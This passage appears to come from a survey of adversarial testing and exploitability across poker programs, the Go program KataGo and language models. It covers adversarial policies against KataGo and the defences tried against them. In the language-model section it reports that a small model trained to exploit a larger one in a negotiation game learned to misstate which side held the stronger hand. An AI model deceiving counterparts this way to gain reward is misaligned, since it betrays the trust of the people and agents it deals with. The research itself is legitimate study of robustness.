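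For the two Hyperborean programs, almost all of the measured loss occurs even if the opponent sticks to planned bets. In contrast, the program that distinguishes every hand loses only 90 (calculated exactly) to a best responder limited to planned bets, but at least 2,403 when the opponent can bet other amounts. Each explanation can therefore account for losses many times larger than the differences between the programs' competition results.

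Local best response gives only a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win, and that bound can be far too low. In the match-up with the negative number in the table, it lost 536 where a perfect opponent would have won 90. The result also depends on when it starts betting. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 when it could use all 56 bets from the first round, because it bet too early, and 5,062 when it waited until the third round.

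Competition results didn't rank the programs by how exploitable they were. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost the least to the adapted opponent.

### Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move, and with 4,096 search steps it is much stronger than the best human players.

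The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting. Two copies of KataGo playing each other would each win half the games, so the adversary gained about 47 percentage points. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. With ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

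The adversary is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses such a group.

KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before the adversary did. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

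KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a version trained this way, which used only 32 search steps. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same version at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports another result for more search.

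| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
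| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show that a defence against known adversaries can fail against a new one. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries but lost 42 per cent of games to the ninth. The rows don't show whether one defence is better than another, because the researchers used different amounts of computing power for the adversaries.

Missing states seem to explain only part of the weakness. KataGo rarely met ring positions in its practice games, and adding a few was enough to stop the original adversary. But small changes in the size of the ring or the stones inside it brought the problem back. By then KataGo had practised on many ring positions and still hadn't learned a general way to judge them, which an amateur can learn from a short explanation.

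In Go, whether a failure counts as a missing state or an error in a covered one therefore depends on which positions count as similar. Training lacks the exact positions of a new attack but includes closely related ones. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said that two of the later attacks, including the one on the transformer program, were still the same attack on ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues did find one quite different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

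The transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. The type of network may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types and reports that doing so lowered an adversary program's attack probability from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent. Since retrained adversaries overcame all the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested, a lower rate against one adversary does not prove that the new network would withstand retrained ones.

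### Language models

More recent studies apply similar tests to language models, but results from ordinary play are again a poor substitute for a best responder. *When Agents Lie* (2026), for example, places one model in a group made up mostly of another and compares their payoffs in several repeated games. In the El Farol game, where going out is worthwhile only if the place isn't too crowded, a single Claude model among Llama models earned between 7.0 and 8.6 on average, while the Llama models earned almost nothing. These payoffs don't measure the Llama models' regret, because that would require comparing the best possible payoff in Claude's seat with what another Llama model would earn there.

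*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a trained exploiter. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B to maximise its own reward in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split, playing against a fixed and much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the large one. Its reward kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. In some conversations the small model misstated which side had the stronger hand and proposed a split in its own favour.

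The researchers repeated the test against agents trained with Advantage Alignment. These agents act much like tit-for-tat players, and the exploiter found no way to take advantage of them and learned to cooperate. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whether a player gains by deviating depends on how the others respond. This result doesn't prove that the agents have zero regret, since a better exploiter might find a weakness.

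Matching pennies has only one state, so missing states are not the problem there. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests six models in a version of the game with unequal prizes. For each prompt, it uses half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how much that action gained. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence range for the gain of an opponent who knows the model's exact probabilities.

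| Model | Gain without a randomizer | Gain with a randomizer | Range for a fully informed opponent, with a randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 8.7 to 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 0 to 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 6.3 to 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0 to 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 0 to 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 0 to 15.5% |

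A model's payoff against an equilibrium opponent would not reveal this weakness, because both of the model's actions then have the same average payoff. Only an opponent who adapts to the model's patterns of play can exploit them.

The gains were much smaller when the models had access to a randomizer, which suggests that much of the problem lies in producing random choices. The last column also gives an upper limit, which no trained exploiter can provide. It can be estimated here because the opponent has few actions to compare. The author designed this analysis after reading the models' replies, so the figures need confirmation on new data.
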